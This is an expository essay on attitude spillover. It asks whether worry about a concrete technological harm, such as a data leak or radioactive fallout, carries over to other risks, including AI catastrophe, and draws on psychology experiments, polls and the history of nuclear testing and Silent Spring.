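# Does concern about one technological harm spill over into concern about others?

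## What counts as spillover and how it can be measured

Attitude spillover is a change in someone's attitude to one thing that results from a change in their attitude to another. Researchers have looked for it after reactor accidents, food scares, epidemics and data leaks. Spillover matters to anyone who warns the public about a danger, because alarm about one technology might make people more willing to listen to warnings about others, or might leave them less able to worry about them.

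Suppose a mother learns that the company that makes her baby monitor has leaked recordings from thousands of homes, including hers. She unplugs the monitor. A month later, her clinic starts using AI software to transcribe appointments, and a pollster asks how worried she is that advanced AI could one day escape human control. The leak may have made her warier of the clinic's software. It may also have raised or lowered the level of worry she reports to the pollster, or had no effect on it.

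The leak is a concrete harm, meaning one that has already happened to identifiable people or places, such as an accident, a data leak or a poisoning. The pollster's question concerns a catastrophic risk, meaning a possible event that would kill or disempower a large part of humanity and that people must imagine because they cannot remember it. There is reason to expect that worry about the first will not spread easily to the second. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, reviewed some thirty years of research on decisions and argued that people feel at risk mostly when they have personally experienced bad consequences, and much less when they read descriptions and statistics. People also picture distant events in abstract terms, which stir little emotion.

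### What "concern" can mean

Worry is a feeling, and it can rise or fall without any change in how likely a person thinks the harm is. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Hsee and colleagues, 2001) contrasts its account with theories of choice in which people simply combine how likely an outcome is with how much they would like or dislike it. In Weber's example, reports of "mad cow disease" frighten people more than reports that use the illness's scientific name, although the name doesn't affect anyone's chance of catching it.

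Attention is the time and thought that people, or newspapers, give to a subject. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people have in mind, which can differ from how worried they say they are when asked about it. For example, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans held that view. But *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as American voters' top priorities that month. When a pollster asks for the single most important problem, each person who switches to AI stops naming another issue, so the combined share naming other issues falls even if nobody worries about them any less.

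Support for policy is also distinct from worry, because a worried person may feel she has already done enough. Weber calls this the single action bias. In the early 1990s, farmers concerned about global warming tended to change their production methods, change how they priced crops, or lobby the government, but they hardly ever did more than one of these. The mother who has unplugged her monitor may likewise see no need for a new privacy law. A study that measures only worry, or only votes, can therefore miss a spillover that another measure would detect.

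### The possible outcomes

The table sets out what the leak might do to three of the mother's worries.

| Outcome | Baby monitors | Other connected devices | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Same | Same | Same |
| Effect on the same hazard only | Rises | Same | Same |
| Effect that fades as hazards become less similar | Rises | Rises less | Rises little or not at all |
| General rise | Rises | Rises | Rises |
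| Crowding out | Rises | Same or falls | Falls |

If the leak never raised her worry about monitors, there was no added worry to spill over, so we can't use the top row to judge whether a real scare would have spread.

Crowding out occurs when a rise in worry about, attention to or support for action on one risk causes a fall in worry, attention or support for another. A prominent version in arguments about AI is the distraction hypothesis, which claims that warnings about AI catastrophe reduce concern about the harms AI does now. This effect would run from the imagined danger to the present one, the opposite direction to the table, and evidence for an effect in one direction does not settle whether there is one in the other.

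Backlash is a turn against a warning, its messengers or the protective measures they propose, caused by the warning itself or the response to it. It doesn't fit in the table because it need not involve a second hazard. For example, campaigners might use the leak to demand a halt to AI research. If the mother feels used and trusts them less as a result, her reaction is backlash rather than the ordinary disagreement of someone who never trusted them.

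A message about one object can also change only the attitude toward a related object. Linne, Glaser and Bohner (2024), in *Lateral attitude change*, call this "displacement" and use "generalization" for changes that reach both the original object and related ones. In their example, a used-car dealer praises an electric car. A customer who distrusts the dealer thinks no better of the car but may like bicycles and buses slightly more, because the reason for the distrust does not apply to them. Similarly, a warning could fail to change opinion on its own subject and still shift opinion on a related one.

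### Five proposed mechanisms

The simplest proposed explanation for spillover is a general bad feeling. *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006) distinguishes risk as feelings, the quick and intuitive reaction to danger, from risk as analysis, and calls reliance on such feelings the "affect heuristic". If the leak puts the mother in a bad mood, and she relies on that mood to judge any danger she is asked about, all her worries should rise together, including those unrelated to technology, such as floods or influenza. Psychologists have tested this prediction with stories of a single death. The rise should also be short, because moods pass.

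A narrower idea is that worry spreads between similar hazards. Weber notes that people who fall ill after a meal come to dislike that food and avoid others that taste or smell like it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes a similar effect in the cheese trade. Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacterial contamination. French rivals were pleased until worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than 25%. Similarity is harder to define for technologies. The psychologist Paul Slovic mapped 81 hazards by how much dread they arouse and how unknown they seem. Nuclear fallout, reactor accidents and nerve gas lie close together at the high end of dread, while DNA technology stands out as unknown. A map drawn beforehand is useful because, after the event, a researcher can find some resemblance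 between almost any two hazards.

The mother might instead draw a conclusion about the people in charge. Slovic calls this an event's "signal value", meaning what it leads people to expect next. Kasperson and colleagues, Slovic among them, made it part of their social amplification framework, which describes how scientists, news media, agencies and social groups strengthen or weaken the information about a risk that reaches the public. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because everyone understands trains, while a small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause a great deal if people take it to mean that nobody understands or controls the hazard. When regulators or company officials resign on grounds of conscience, the public may infer that the managers are hiding the risks and "cannot be trusted". That inference applies to everything the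 same institutions run, however little it resembles a baby monitor, so concern could plausibly spread this way from a concrete harm to a catastrophic risk. Kasperson and colleagues suggested that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor may even have raised concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering, but they gave no measurements, so this should be treated as a hypothesis.

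The finite pool of worry hypothesis predicts the opposite of spillover. It holds that people have a limited capacity to worry, so a new worry displaces old ones. Weber traces the idea to work by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer in 1991 and describes a later test with Argentine farmers. The farmers rated their worry about politics, weather and climate, the cost of supplies, and crop prices from 0 to 10 in two versions of a farm decision. The second version added a forecast of bad growing conditions. Worry about climate rose, as expected, and worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. Weber doesn't mention a control group that answered twice without the forecast, so some of the fall may have come from answering the same questions again. A related hypothesis, the finite pool of attention, holds that attention is limited in this way, whether or not worry is. The two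 hypotheses should be tested separately, because Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that attention to climate change fell during the COVID-19 pandemic while worry about it did not.

Issue linkage occurs when politicians, negotiators or campaigners deliberately join two issues in an argument, a bargain, a bill or a coalition. In the mechanisms described so far, the connection forms instead in the mind of the person who worries. The term comes from the study of international relations, where the political scientist Ernst Haas used it in a 1980 article, *Why Collaborate?*, to explain why states build lasting forms of cooperation. Haas argued that as knowledge changes, and governments' objectives change with it, governments redefine the issue and begin to treat separate matters together. He drew examples from regimes for money,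 the oceans and technology transfer. A privacy group and a group worried about AI catastrophe could similarly back one bill. Their alliance would not show that any citizen's worry had spread from one issue to the other, and it might succeed without that happening.

### How distrust can imitate spillover

*How to Measure Behavioral Spillovers* (Galizzi and Whitmarsh, 2019) defines a behavioural spillover as the observable and causal effect of a change in one behaviour on a different, later one. Spillover between attitudes must also be causal, and much of the evidence does not establish this. People who worry about one technology usually worry about others. Spillover could explain this, but so could a common cause, such as distrust, anxiety or political outlook, that raises several worries at once. Weber cites studies in which women rated health, safety and financial risks higher than men did,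 and others in which people's worldview influenced how they saw many hazards.

An invented example shows how closely a shared cause can imitate spillover. Suppose 800 people rate their worry about data leaks and their worry about AI catastrophe from 0 to 10. Half distrust large institutions and half trust them. Both ratings start at 5 for everyone. Distrust adds 1 point to each rating, and trust subtracts 1. Personal circumstances then add or subtract another point, with equal chances and independently for each rating.

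Among the 400 distrustful people, 100 score 5 on both worries, 100 score 7 on both, and 200 score 5 on one and 7 on the other. The 400 trusting people divide in the same way between 3 and 5. Across the whole group, each worry has a variance of 2 and the covariance between them is 1, so the correlation is 1/2, or 0.5, which is strong for survey research. An analyst fitting a line to the answers would predict half a point more worry about AI catastrophe for each extra point of worry about leaks.

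Now a large leak raises everyone's worry about leaks by 2 points. In this invented population, only distrust connects the two worries, and the leak has not changed anyone's distrust. Worry about AI catastrophe therefore stays the same, although the analyst's line predicted a rise of 1 point.

The correlation after the leak is still 0.5, because adding 2 to everyone's score does not change who scores higher than whom. It would also be 0.5 if the leak had raised both worries by 2 points, so the same correlation is compatible with no spillover and with complete spillover. Within the distrustful half, the two worries are unrelated, so an analyst who had measured distrust perfectly could have discovered the mistake. Real questionnaires measure such traits only roughly, so some of the false connection remains after adjusting for them.

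Distrust that people already had before an accident can make them worry about several technologies at once, which can be mistaken for spillover. But if the accident itself creates distrust, that distrust can spread worry to other technologies, as Kasperson and colleagues describe. Researchers can separate the two only by measuring distrust both before and after the accident.

### What each kind of study can show

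A survey that questions people only once can establish which worries go together and how strongly, but little more. Even a negative correlation doesn't show that one worry reduces another. Argentine farmers who worried more about politics worried less about climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47 in the two versions of the task, and Weber reads this as some indication of a finite pool of worry. But these correlations come from comparing different farmers. Farmers with irrigated land may have less to fear from drought and more to lose from taxes, and such differences could produce the same pattern even if everyone's capacity for worry were unlimited.

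Researchers running a repeated survey ask a new sample the same question each time, which reveals trends. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven percentage points more than a year earlier. This rise is only the net change. Perhaps 7% of workers became worried and none stopped, or 15% became worried and 8% stopped. If worry about another technology rose over the same year, the survey would not show whether the same workers accounted for both rises.

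A panel follows the same people over time. It can show whether those whose worry about leaks grew most were also those whose worry about AI grew most. It also rules out fixed traits as an explanation, because a person's lifelong distrust cannot explain a change between March and June. But another event, such as a film, an election or a war, may have changed both worries between the two interviews. Galizzi and Whitmarsh therefore list surveys at several points in time among the methods that do not identify causes by themselves.

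When an outside event strikes one region and spares a similar one, researchers can compare how concern changes in the two. Suppose worry about AI rises by 1.5 points in a region where a leak occurred and by 1 point in a similar region without one. The estimated effect of the leak is then half a point. This estimate assumes that worry would have changed by the same amount in both regions without the leak. News of a serious accident also usually reaches other regions, where it could raise worry too.

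In a randomised experiment, participants are randomly assigned to read about the leak or something harmless. Both groups then contain about as many distrustful people, so distrust cannot explain a difference between them. This is the strongest design for the question, but participants may guess what the researcher hopes to see, and reading a story on a screen has a much weaker effect than hearing that strangers have listened to one's child. Few studies return weeks later to see whether the effect has lasted. Those that do may lose more people from one group than the other, and the groups are then no longer random. In a waste-sorting experiment in Hangzhou described by Galizzi and Whitmarsh, 80 of the 100 people who heard environmental appeals remained after three months, compared with 36 of the 100 who earned rewards.

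Even a flawless randomised experiment shows only that a story about one hazard changed concern about another. The story may have done so directly, rather than through concern about the first hazard. For example, an article about leaked recordings that mentions in passing how fast AI is advancing could raise both concerns without either affecting the other. To prevent this, a story about the first hazard should contain nothing about the second.

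### The transfer ratio

Showing that worry spreads leaves open how much of it does. Galizzi and Whitmarsh propose an elasticity, the percentage change in the second behaviour divided by the percentage change in the first. Percentages suit quantities with a true zero, such as litres of water, but not ratings of worry. A rise from 2 to 3 on a scale that starts at 1 is a rise of 50%; renumber the scale to start at 0 and the same answers go from 1 to 2, a rise of 100%. A plainer measure avoids the problem. The transfer ratio is the change in the second worry divided by the change in the first, both on the same scale:

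transfer ratio = change in second worry ÷ change in first worry

If the first worry rose, a ratio of 1 means that the second rose by the same amount, 0 means that it did not change, and a negative ratio means that it fell.

We can calculate a transfer ratio from the experiment by Linne and colleagues, although it concerned grades rather than worries. They asked 124 students to grade two middling essays on a scale from 1.0 (best) to 4.0 (the lowest pass). After grading the first essay, the students learned that a professor had given it either 1.0 or 3.7, assigned at random, and they graded it again. Then they graded the second essay, on which the professor had expressed no opinion. The first essay's average grade was 2.22 among students who had heard the good mark and 2.56 among those who had heard the bad one, a difference of 0.34. For the second essay, the averages were 1.90 and 2.32, a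 difference of 0.42. The transfer ratio is 0.42 divided by 0.34, or about 1.2.

The estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the professor's influence grew from the first essay to the second. Based on the test statistics, the true difference for the first essay could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. If the second difference is held at 0.42, the ratio of the second to the first could be as low as 0.7 or higher than 4.

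The ratio of the second change to the first is even less useful when the first change is tiny. The 65 students who had refused to alter their first grade differed by only 0.08 on the first essay and by 0.49 on the second. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a ratio of about 6, which isn't meaningful. It is more sensible to report that the second judgment moved and the first did not, which is the displacement that Linne and colleagues were looking for. They treat this result with caution because these students were not a random group.

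The ratio also misleads when the second change is indistinguishable from zero. If worry about leaks rises by 2 points and worry about AI catastrophe rises by 0.2, with a margin of error of 0.6 on the second figure, the ratio of 0.1 suggests weak transfer, but the data are consistent with anything from −0.2, which would be mild crowding out, to 0.4. The ratio also can't compare different kinds of measures, such as a rating of worry and a share of news coverage. Even when both worries are rated on the same scale, people who already rate AI catastrophe at 9 out of 10 have almost no room to report more worry about it after a leak.

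## Laboratory experiments with stories of a single death

The idea that a bad mood can raise every worry at once draws heavily on four experiments that the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky published in 1983 as *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*. In the first, 72 people read short news items. A control group read only filler items, while the other three groups also read about one person's death, from leukaemia in one group, a fire in another and homicide in the third. Everyone then rated how much they worried about 18 causes of death and estimated how many people die of each in a year.

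Johnson and Tversky expected the story to have its strongest effect on its own subject and a weaker effect on causes that resembled it less. After the fire story, estimates for fire should have risen most, those for other accidents somewhat less, and those for leukaemia hardly at all. The availability heuristic, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described a decade earlier, gave them good reason to expect this. Under this heuristic, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a story about a fire brings to mind fires rather than cancers.

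People who had read about a death gave estimates 74% higher on average than the control group's, and 133% higher if the death was a homicide. Estimates for causes similar to the one in the story rose no more than estimates for the rest. The correlations between similarity and the size of the rise were −0.06, −0.32 and 0.21 for the three stories, whereas an effect that weakened for less similar causes would have produced a strong positive correlation. If estimates for the other causes rose by about the same percentage as those for the story's own cause, the transfer ratio was roughly 1, although for estimated deaths rather than worry.

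With only 18 causes, a correlation of 0.21 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the data can't rule out a weaker gradient. The later experiments add some evidence against one, because they found the same pattern with other stories. An account of a fatal stabbing raised estimates for homicide no more than it raised estimates for unrelated risks such as natural hazards. An account of a happy event lowered all estimates by a comparable amount.

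Johnson and Tversky concluded that the stories worked by changing the reader's mood. The happy story supports this conclusion, because a report of a death might raise estimates simply by making people think about death, but that would not explain why good news lowers them. The stories about a death also raised estimates for unrelated risks as much as for similar ones, which counts against the suspicion that participants were trying to please the researchers. Someone who had guessed the purpose of a story about leukaemia would presumably have raised the estimate for leukaemia, not the one for floods.

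No one appears to have published a direct replication of the 1983 experiments. This is a serious gap because the four groups in the first experiment averaged only 18 people, and large effects from small groups often shrink when someone repeats the study. Researchers have repeated a related experiment, first published in 2000, in which telling people that a technology was riskier made them think it less beneficial, and telling them it was more beneficial made them think it less risky. In two large studies, Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*) again found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit across three technologies. One part of the replication failed, as describing a technology's benefits as low did not raise its perceived risk. They also found evidence that the relationship can depend on a mood unrelated to the technology.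 This supports the view that feelings influence what people think of a technology, but it doesn't test whether a feeling about one technology changes judgments of another.

### Fear and anger

A leaked recording may make people angry rather than afraid. *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (DeSteno, Petty and colleagues, 2000) reported four studies in which the effect of a mood depended on the particular emotion, not only on whether it was pleasant. The 1983 results suggest instead that all unpleasant feelings work alike, in which case the difference between anger and fear hardly matters.

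Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, reported that fear and anger have opposite effects on how people judge risk. Under their appraisal-tendency framework, each emotion comes with a view of the world that shapes later judgments. Fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and out of one's control, and anger with a sense of certainty and control. The framework predicts that fearful people will be pessimistic about risks, while angry people will be about as optimistic as happy ones. Lerner and Keltner found this pattern both in people who were habitually fearful or angry and in people they had made afraid or angry. If they are right, a scandal that mainly angers the public could reduce its other worries.

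Much of this work began with student samples, but the finding also appeared in the wider population. In *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) studied a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 after the September 11 attacks. Fear increased their estimates of risk and their plans for precautions, and anger decreased both. This was true both of emotions provoked in the study and of emotions people already had.

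In December 2025, Lu, Efendić and Feldman published *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, an independent replication of the first three of Lerner and Keltner's four studies. They had their design reviewed and accepted before they collected any data. They measured how angry, fearful, happy and hopeful 780 American online workers usually were. The participants then rated their chances of experiencing 23 events, such as developing cancer or getting a good job offer, compared with other workers of their own age and gender. The table shows how anger and fear related to optimism. A negative number means that people with more of the emotion were more pessimistic.

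| Events judged | Anger alone | Anger, with fear and happiness held constant | Fear alone | Fear, with anger and happiness held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 events | −0.15 | 0.22 | −0.39 | −0.21 |
| Good events | 0.06 | 0.68 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| Bad events | −0.28 | −0.20 | −0.36 | −0.22 |

The "alone" columns are correlations and the others are regression coefficients, so only their signs are comparable. The results for fear matched the predictions throughout. Angrier people were more optimistic about all the events combined, which Lu and colleagues count as support for the framework. But that result depends on good events, such as winning an award. Like fearful people, angry people were pessimistic about bad events, which are the ones relevant to worry. The original study had reported that angry people were optimistic about both good and bad events.

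The first column also shows that, over all 23 events, angrier people were slightly less optimistic. They were more optimistic only when the analysis held fear and happiness constant. Angry people tend to be fearful too, and the two traits had a correlation of 0.54. The prediction therefore concerns the effect of anger when fear is held constant, whereas a real scandal is likely to provoke both. The replication also found that angry people were more willing to take gambles, as predicted, but not that fearful people were less willing. Chambers (2024) handled the peer review, *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, in which one reviewer called the replication partially successful.

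The replication's results for dangers fit the simpler account, in which any bad feeling makes the future look worse. They can't confirm it, because the replication compares people with different temperaments, and temperament can make someone worry about many things without one worry causing another. Lu and colleagues did not replicate the fourth original study, in which Lerner and Keltner provoked the emotions, although it is the closest of the four to Johnson and Tversky's design.

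### Remembered cases or feelings

Researchers have also asked whether feelings drive judgments of risk at all, or whether people mostly count the cases they know. If a scare works by adding an example to memory, it should change judgments of that hazard and perhaps similar ones, but if it works through feeling, it could change judgments of any hazard.

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tested how well four possible mechanisms fitted people's judgments of which of two risks kills more people a year. Recall of actual cases was one of the two that fitted best. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, then compared recall with dread. They gave 33 students in Basel all 276 pairs of 24 cancers and asked which cancer in each pair kills more people in Switzerland. The students also reported how many deaths from each cancer they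 could recall among family, friends and acquaintances, and rated the cancers on 12 characteristics that make up a dread score. Where both methods gave a prediction, the number of remembered deaths predicted 74% of the choices and dread predicted 54%, little better than chance.

Dread mattered more when Pachur and colleagues asked how much the government should spend to prevent a single death from each cancer. Recall and dread predicted people's answers to this question about equally well, at 60% and 62%. Dread thus seems to influence what people want done about a risk more than how common they think it is.

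News coverage had a negligible role. In a second study, with 85 students and 41 causes of death, participants remembered an average of 126 instances of death by flood from news, films and novels, and almost none from their own social circle. Their median estimate for Switzerland was 15 flood deaths a year. This is compatible with the 1983 result, in which one short news item raised every estimate, because the two studies measured different things. Pachur and colleagues examined why a person ranks one cause above another, so their method could not have detected a bad mood that doubled every estimate and left the ranking unchanged. Their dread score also measures the feeling a hazard itself arouses, whereas Johnson and Tversky's stories created a feeling that readers carried over to other hazards.

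Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, manipulated both recall and feeling, which neither of these studies did. In the experiment, 143 American online workers judged 11 risks. For each risk, a computer chose at random whether to ask the participant to recall two or eight deaths among people they knew, and whether to show a picture, such as a car crash. Efendić analysed the logarithms of the answers because they varied so widely. At least one participant's estimate of yearly skin-cancer deaths exceeded the population of the United States. Asking for eight deaths rather than two raised the median estimate of yearly deaths from 25,000 to 30,000, and the median sum that participants would spend to save one life from 40,000 to 50,000 dollars. The pictures had no detectable effect on either answer.

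This result is weaker evidence against the influence of feeling than it looks, because the pictures barely changed how participants felt about the risks. The average rating moved from 18.5 to 17.4 on a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant). Efendić acknowledges that the recall manipulation may have worked better than the pictures. The design would also make the kind of effect that Johnson and Tversky reported harder to detect. Each participant saw pictures for some risks and not for others. If a gruesome picture lowered someone's mood for several minutes, it would also raise their estimates for the next risks, including those without pictures, and the difference between the two conditions would shrink. Efendić found no change in reported feelings between the first risk and the last, which is some reassurance, but participants were asked how they felt about the risk on the screen, not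 about their general mood.

The recall result is also ambiguous. In 62.5% of the judgments, participants could not name anyone who had died of the risk in question. Being asked for eight names may have suggested that such deaths are common, whatever the participant remembered. Efendić's further analysis suggested that recall and feeling are stages of one process rather than competing explanations. Recalling more deaths appeared to make people feel worse, and that feeling then appeared to raise their judgments, but the estimate for this chain only just excluded zero.

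### From familiar deaths to catastrophe

Johnson and Tversky's participants, like those in Basel, were students, who have less experience of illness and death than the wider public. They also answered within minutes of reading the story, too soon to show whether the rise outlasted the mood. Outside the laboratory, worry about unrelated hazards did not show such a general rise in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima reactor accident.

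The causes of death were also familiar, such as leukaemia and fire, and each has a yearly toll that participants can guess too high or too low. A catastrophe that has never happened has a yearly toll of zero, so raising an estimate of zero by 74% would not change it. To extend the experiment to catastrophic risk, researchers would have to ask how worried participants are or how likely they think the event is ever to occur, and mood might affect those answers differently.

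No one can recall an acquaintance who died in such a catastrophe, either. The closest comparison in these experiments is the judgments for which Efendić's participants could not recall any deaths. Neither the request for more cases nor the picture had a detectable effect on those judgments.

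## Radioactive fallout, pesticides and the fear of nuclear war

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984), a history of American attitudes to nuclear weapons, reports that the year's tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of ocean and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen working 85 miles from the site. The fishermen and their boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, became news around the world. Within weeks the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

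The ash was fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that later settles or falls with rain. Fallout was a concrete harm, while nuclear war between the superpowers was a catastrophic risk. The two dangers were unusually closely connected, because a war would release the same dust in far greater amounts. In Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach*, fallout from a war in the northern hemisphere drifts south until it kills the last survivors in Australia. If worry about a concrete harm ever carries over to a catastrophic risk, it should have done so here.

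### Strontium-90 in milk and teeth

Americans worried most about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body handles much like calcium. *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*, from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, describes how fallout from tests in Nevada blew east, fell with rain on pastures, and passed through cows' milk into children's bones and teeth. By 1959 strontium-90 was turning up in American wheat and milk, and the *Saturday Evening Post* ran a two-part feature called "Fallout: The Silent Killer".

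In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested that scientists could measure children's exposure to fallout by collecting their baby teeth. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, a citizens' group in St. Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information, set out to do this, and the Public Health Service paid for a laboratory at Washington University. *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths* (2023) reports that the survey collected over 300,000 teeth. St. Louis children born in 1963 had, on average, about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950.

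The UNC Gillings School credits the survey with leading to the treaty that ended most above-ground tests in 1963. The fifty-fold figure cannot have contributed, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, the physician Eric Reiss presented earlier results to the US Senate in testimony supporting the treaty, but negotiators had already agreed on its terms by then.

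Experts disagreed widely about how much harm fallout did. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, Time's *The Atom* reported the chemist Linus Pauling's estimate that a single 50-megaton bomb would cause 40,000 babies to be born with physical defects over the next few generations. Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, called the danger "grossly and improperly exaggerated".

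Campaigners used the fear of fallout to win support for disarmament. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began in 1957, and one of its advertisements showed Benjamin Spock, the country's most famous baby doctor, frowning at a young girl under the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". In May 1960 thousands of people attended a SANE rally in New York, where speakers called for an end to the nuclear arms race. This was issue linkage, but the turnout does not show that worry about fallout in milk had made anyone more afraid of war.

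Polls of the time don't establish it either. By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to testing, a figure that Boyer takes from a 1965 article by the political scientist Eugene Rosi. In the same year, 64% named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem. These two opinions may have had separate causes. Boyer also notes that opposition to testing fell when relations with the Soviet Union grew tense and rose when they improved. That is the opposite of what should have happened if fear of war simply added to fear of fallout. Many Americans apparently decided that a dangerous rival made tests necessary. Fear of war could therefore reduce support for action against fallout, even if worry about fallout itself stayed the same.

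### From fallout to pesticides

In 1962 the biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, which attacked the careless use of DDT and other pesticides. Early in the book she follows strontium-90 from rain to soil, into grass and grain, and then into human bones, before following pesticides along a similar route. Environment & Society Portal's *The Power of a Book* argues that the comparison made her task much easier, because readers already knew that radiation was invisible, unavoidable and threatening. Carson also wrote about the radio operator of the *Lucky Dragon*. The historian Ralph Lutts examined the connection in a 1985 article, *Chemical Fallout*, which Environment & Society Portal's *Further Reading* recommends on why Americans responded so well to the book.

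Fallout and pesticides are alike in ways that matter to ordinary readers. Both are invisible products of modern science that build up in the body and reach children through food. The case therefore fits the idea that worry spreads between similar hazards. Carson pointed out the similarity herself at the time, but this shows only that she expected the comparison to persuade people. To measure its effect, a researcher would have had to give some readers a version of her text without it.

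The thalidomide scandal could also have prepared the public for Carson's warnings about pesticides. Cronon, in *The Fallout of Silent Spring*, writes that the scandal, which broke in 1961 over a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, fuelled fears of invisible harms from science and experts. Readers who had lost faith in experts over thalidomide might have believed Carson even without nuclear testing. Fallout, thalidomide and pesticides were also all concrete harms, so even proof that worry about one affected worry about another would leave open whether such worry extends to a catastrophe that has never happened.

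### From weapons to nuclear power

The historian Spencer Weart proposed another kind of transfer in his 1988 book *Nuclear Fear*. He argued that people associated atomic energy with deadly rays and the end of the world decades before Hiroshima, that the bomb made these associations far more powerful, and that people then extended them to civilian reactors. On this account, much of the opposition to nuclear power in the 1970s came from a fear of bombs.

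Boyer describes a link that worked the other way, suggesting that in the 1960s hopes for the "peaceful atom" partly neutralised fears of the destructive one. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 1961, promised cheap power, medical wonders and reactors in "park-like settings". In a 1967 speech on whether people should fear the nuclear future, he said they had no need to, without mentioning weapons. Both accounts could be true if feelings about the atom affect opinion of both technologies. Good news about reactors could then make bombs seem less frightening, and fear of bombs could make reactors seem more frightening. But neither historian's evidence rules out that people judged each technology separately. Reactors have their own dangers, including accidents and radioactive waste. The Atomic Energy Commission also ran the weapons programme while promoting nuclear power,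 so anyone who stopped trusting it over fallout had a reason to doubt what it said about reactors.

Baron and Herzog (2020), in *Public Opinion on Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons*, observed that scholars had often assumed a link between attitudes to nuclear energy and nuclear weapons without testing it systematically. They first studied a nationally representative sample of 904 Americans and confirmed that the two attitudes are correlated. A common cause, such as distrust of government or a general dislike of risky technology, could explain this. In a second study, with 1,003 participants, they found that persuasive information about each technology affected opinion of the other. They concluded that attitudes to weapons may drive attitudes to energy.

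The second study provides better evidence of causation than the first, but Baron and Herzog call it exploratory. The information about weapons may also have affected opinion of reactors directly, for instance by reminding readers that reactors also contain radioactive material. In *Dynamic Constraint and the Politics of Nuclear Attitudes*, Baron (2022) studied this relationship using formal causal models, which specify which attitudes affect which others. The title refers to the political scientist Philip Converse's idea that beliefs constrain one another if changing one leads a person to change another. Both works deal with whether people favour or oppose a technology, but someone can oppose nuclear power because of its cost without being afraid of it.

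Recent trends suggest that any link between fear of nuclear weapons and opposition to nuclear power is too weak to determine national opinion. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the perceived risk from nuclear weapons stayed lower for decades after the Cold War, then rose substantially, particularly after Russia went to war with Ukraine. Its source is the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine behind the Doomsday Clock, so this may reflect experts' views more than the public's. Yet in May 2026 Bisconti Research (2026), a commercial polling firm, found that about three-quarters of 1,016 Americans favoured nuclear energy, the highest share since its series began in 1983. Other changes, such as the case for nuclear power as a climate remedy, may have outweighed any effect of the fear of war.

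### After the test ban

The US Senate ratified the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 24 September 1963. The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the air, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. Strontium-90 in children's teeth declined sharply afterwards, but the arms race continued. Boyer reports that the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, although the earlier period included a halt of almost three years. Both superpowers kept building missiles, and American engineers found ways to put up to sixteen separately aimed warheads on a single missile.

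Public interest in the subject nevertheless collapsed. The share of Americans who named war as the most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965, and the issue soon disappeared from the list. American magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. The Student Peace Union, whose national conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, drew 25 in spring 1964 and disbanded.

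These figures measure attention, and worry may have fallen less. In a 1969 Gallup poll that asked for the two or three most important problems, 63% mentioned the Vietnam War and only 2% the danger of nuclear war. Yet during a blackout in the north-eastern United States in November 1965, many people assumed that a nuclear war had begun.

One explanation is that the treaty ended the concrete harm of fallout and so removed the everyday reason to think about nuclear war. Boyer calls this a "loss of immediacy". In 1967 the psychiatrist Jerome Frank remarked that people scarcely think about a missile that is ready to launch because they can't see, feel, taste or smell it. Radical students who went into poor neighbourhoods in 1963 and 1964 to organise the residents found that the residents cared far more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

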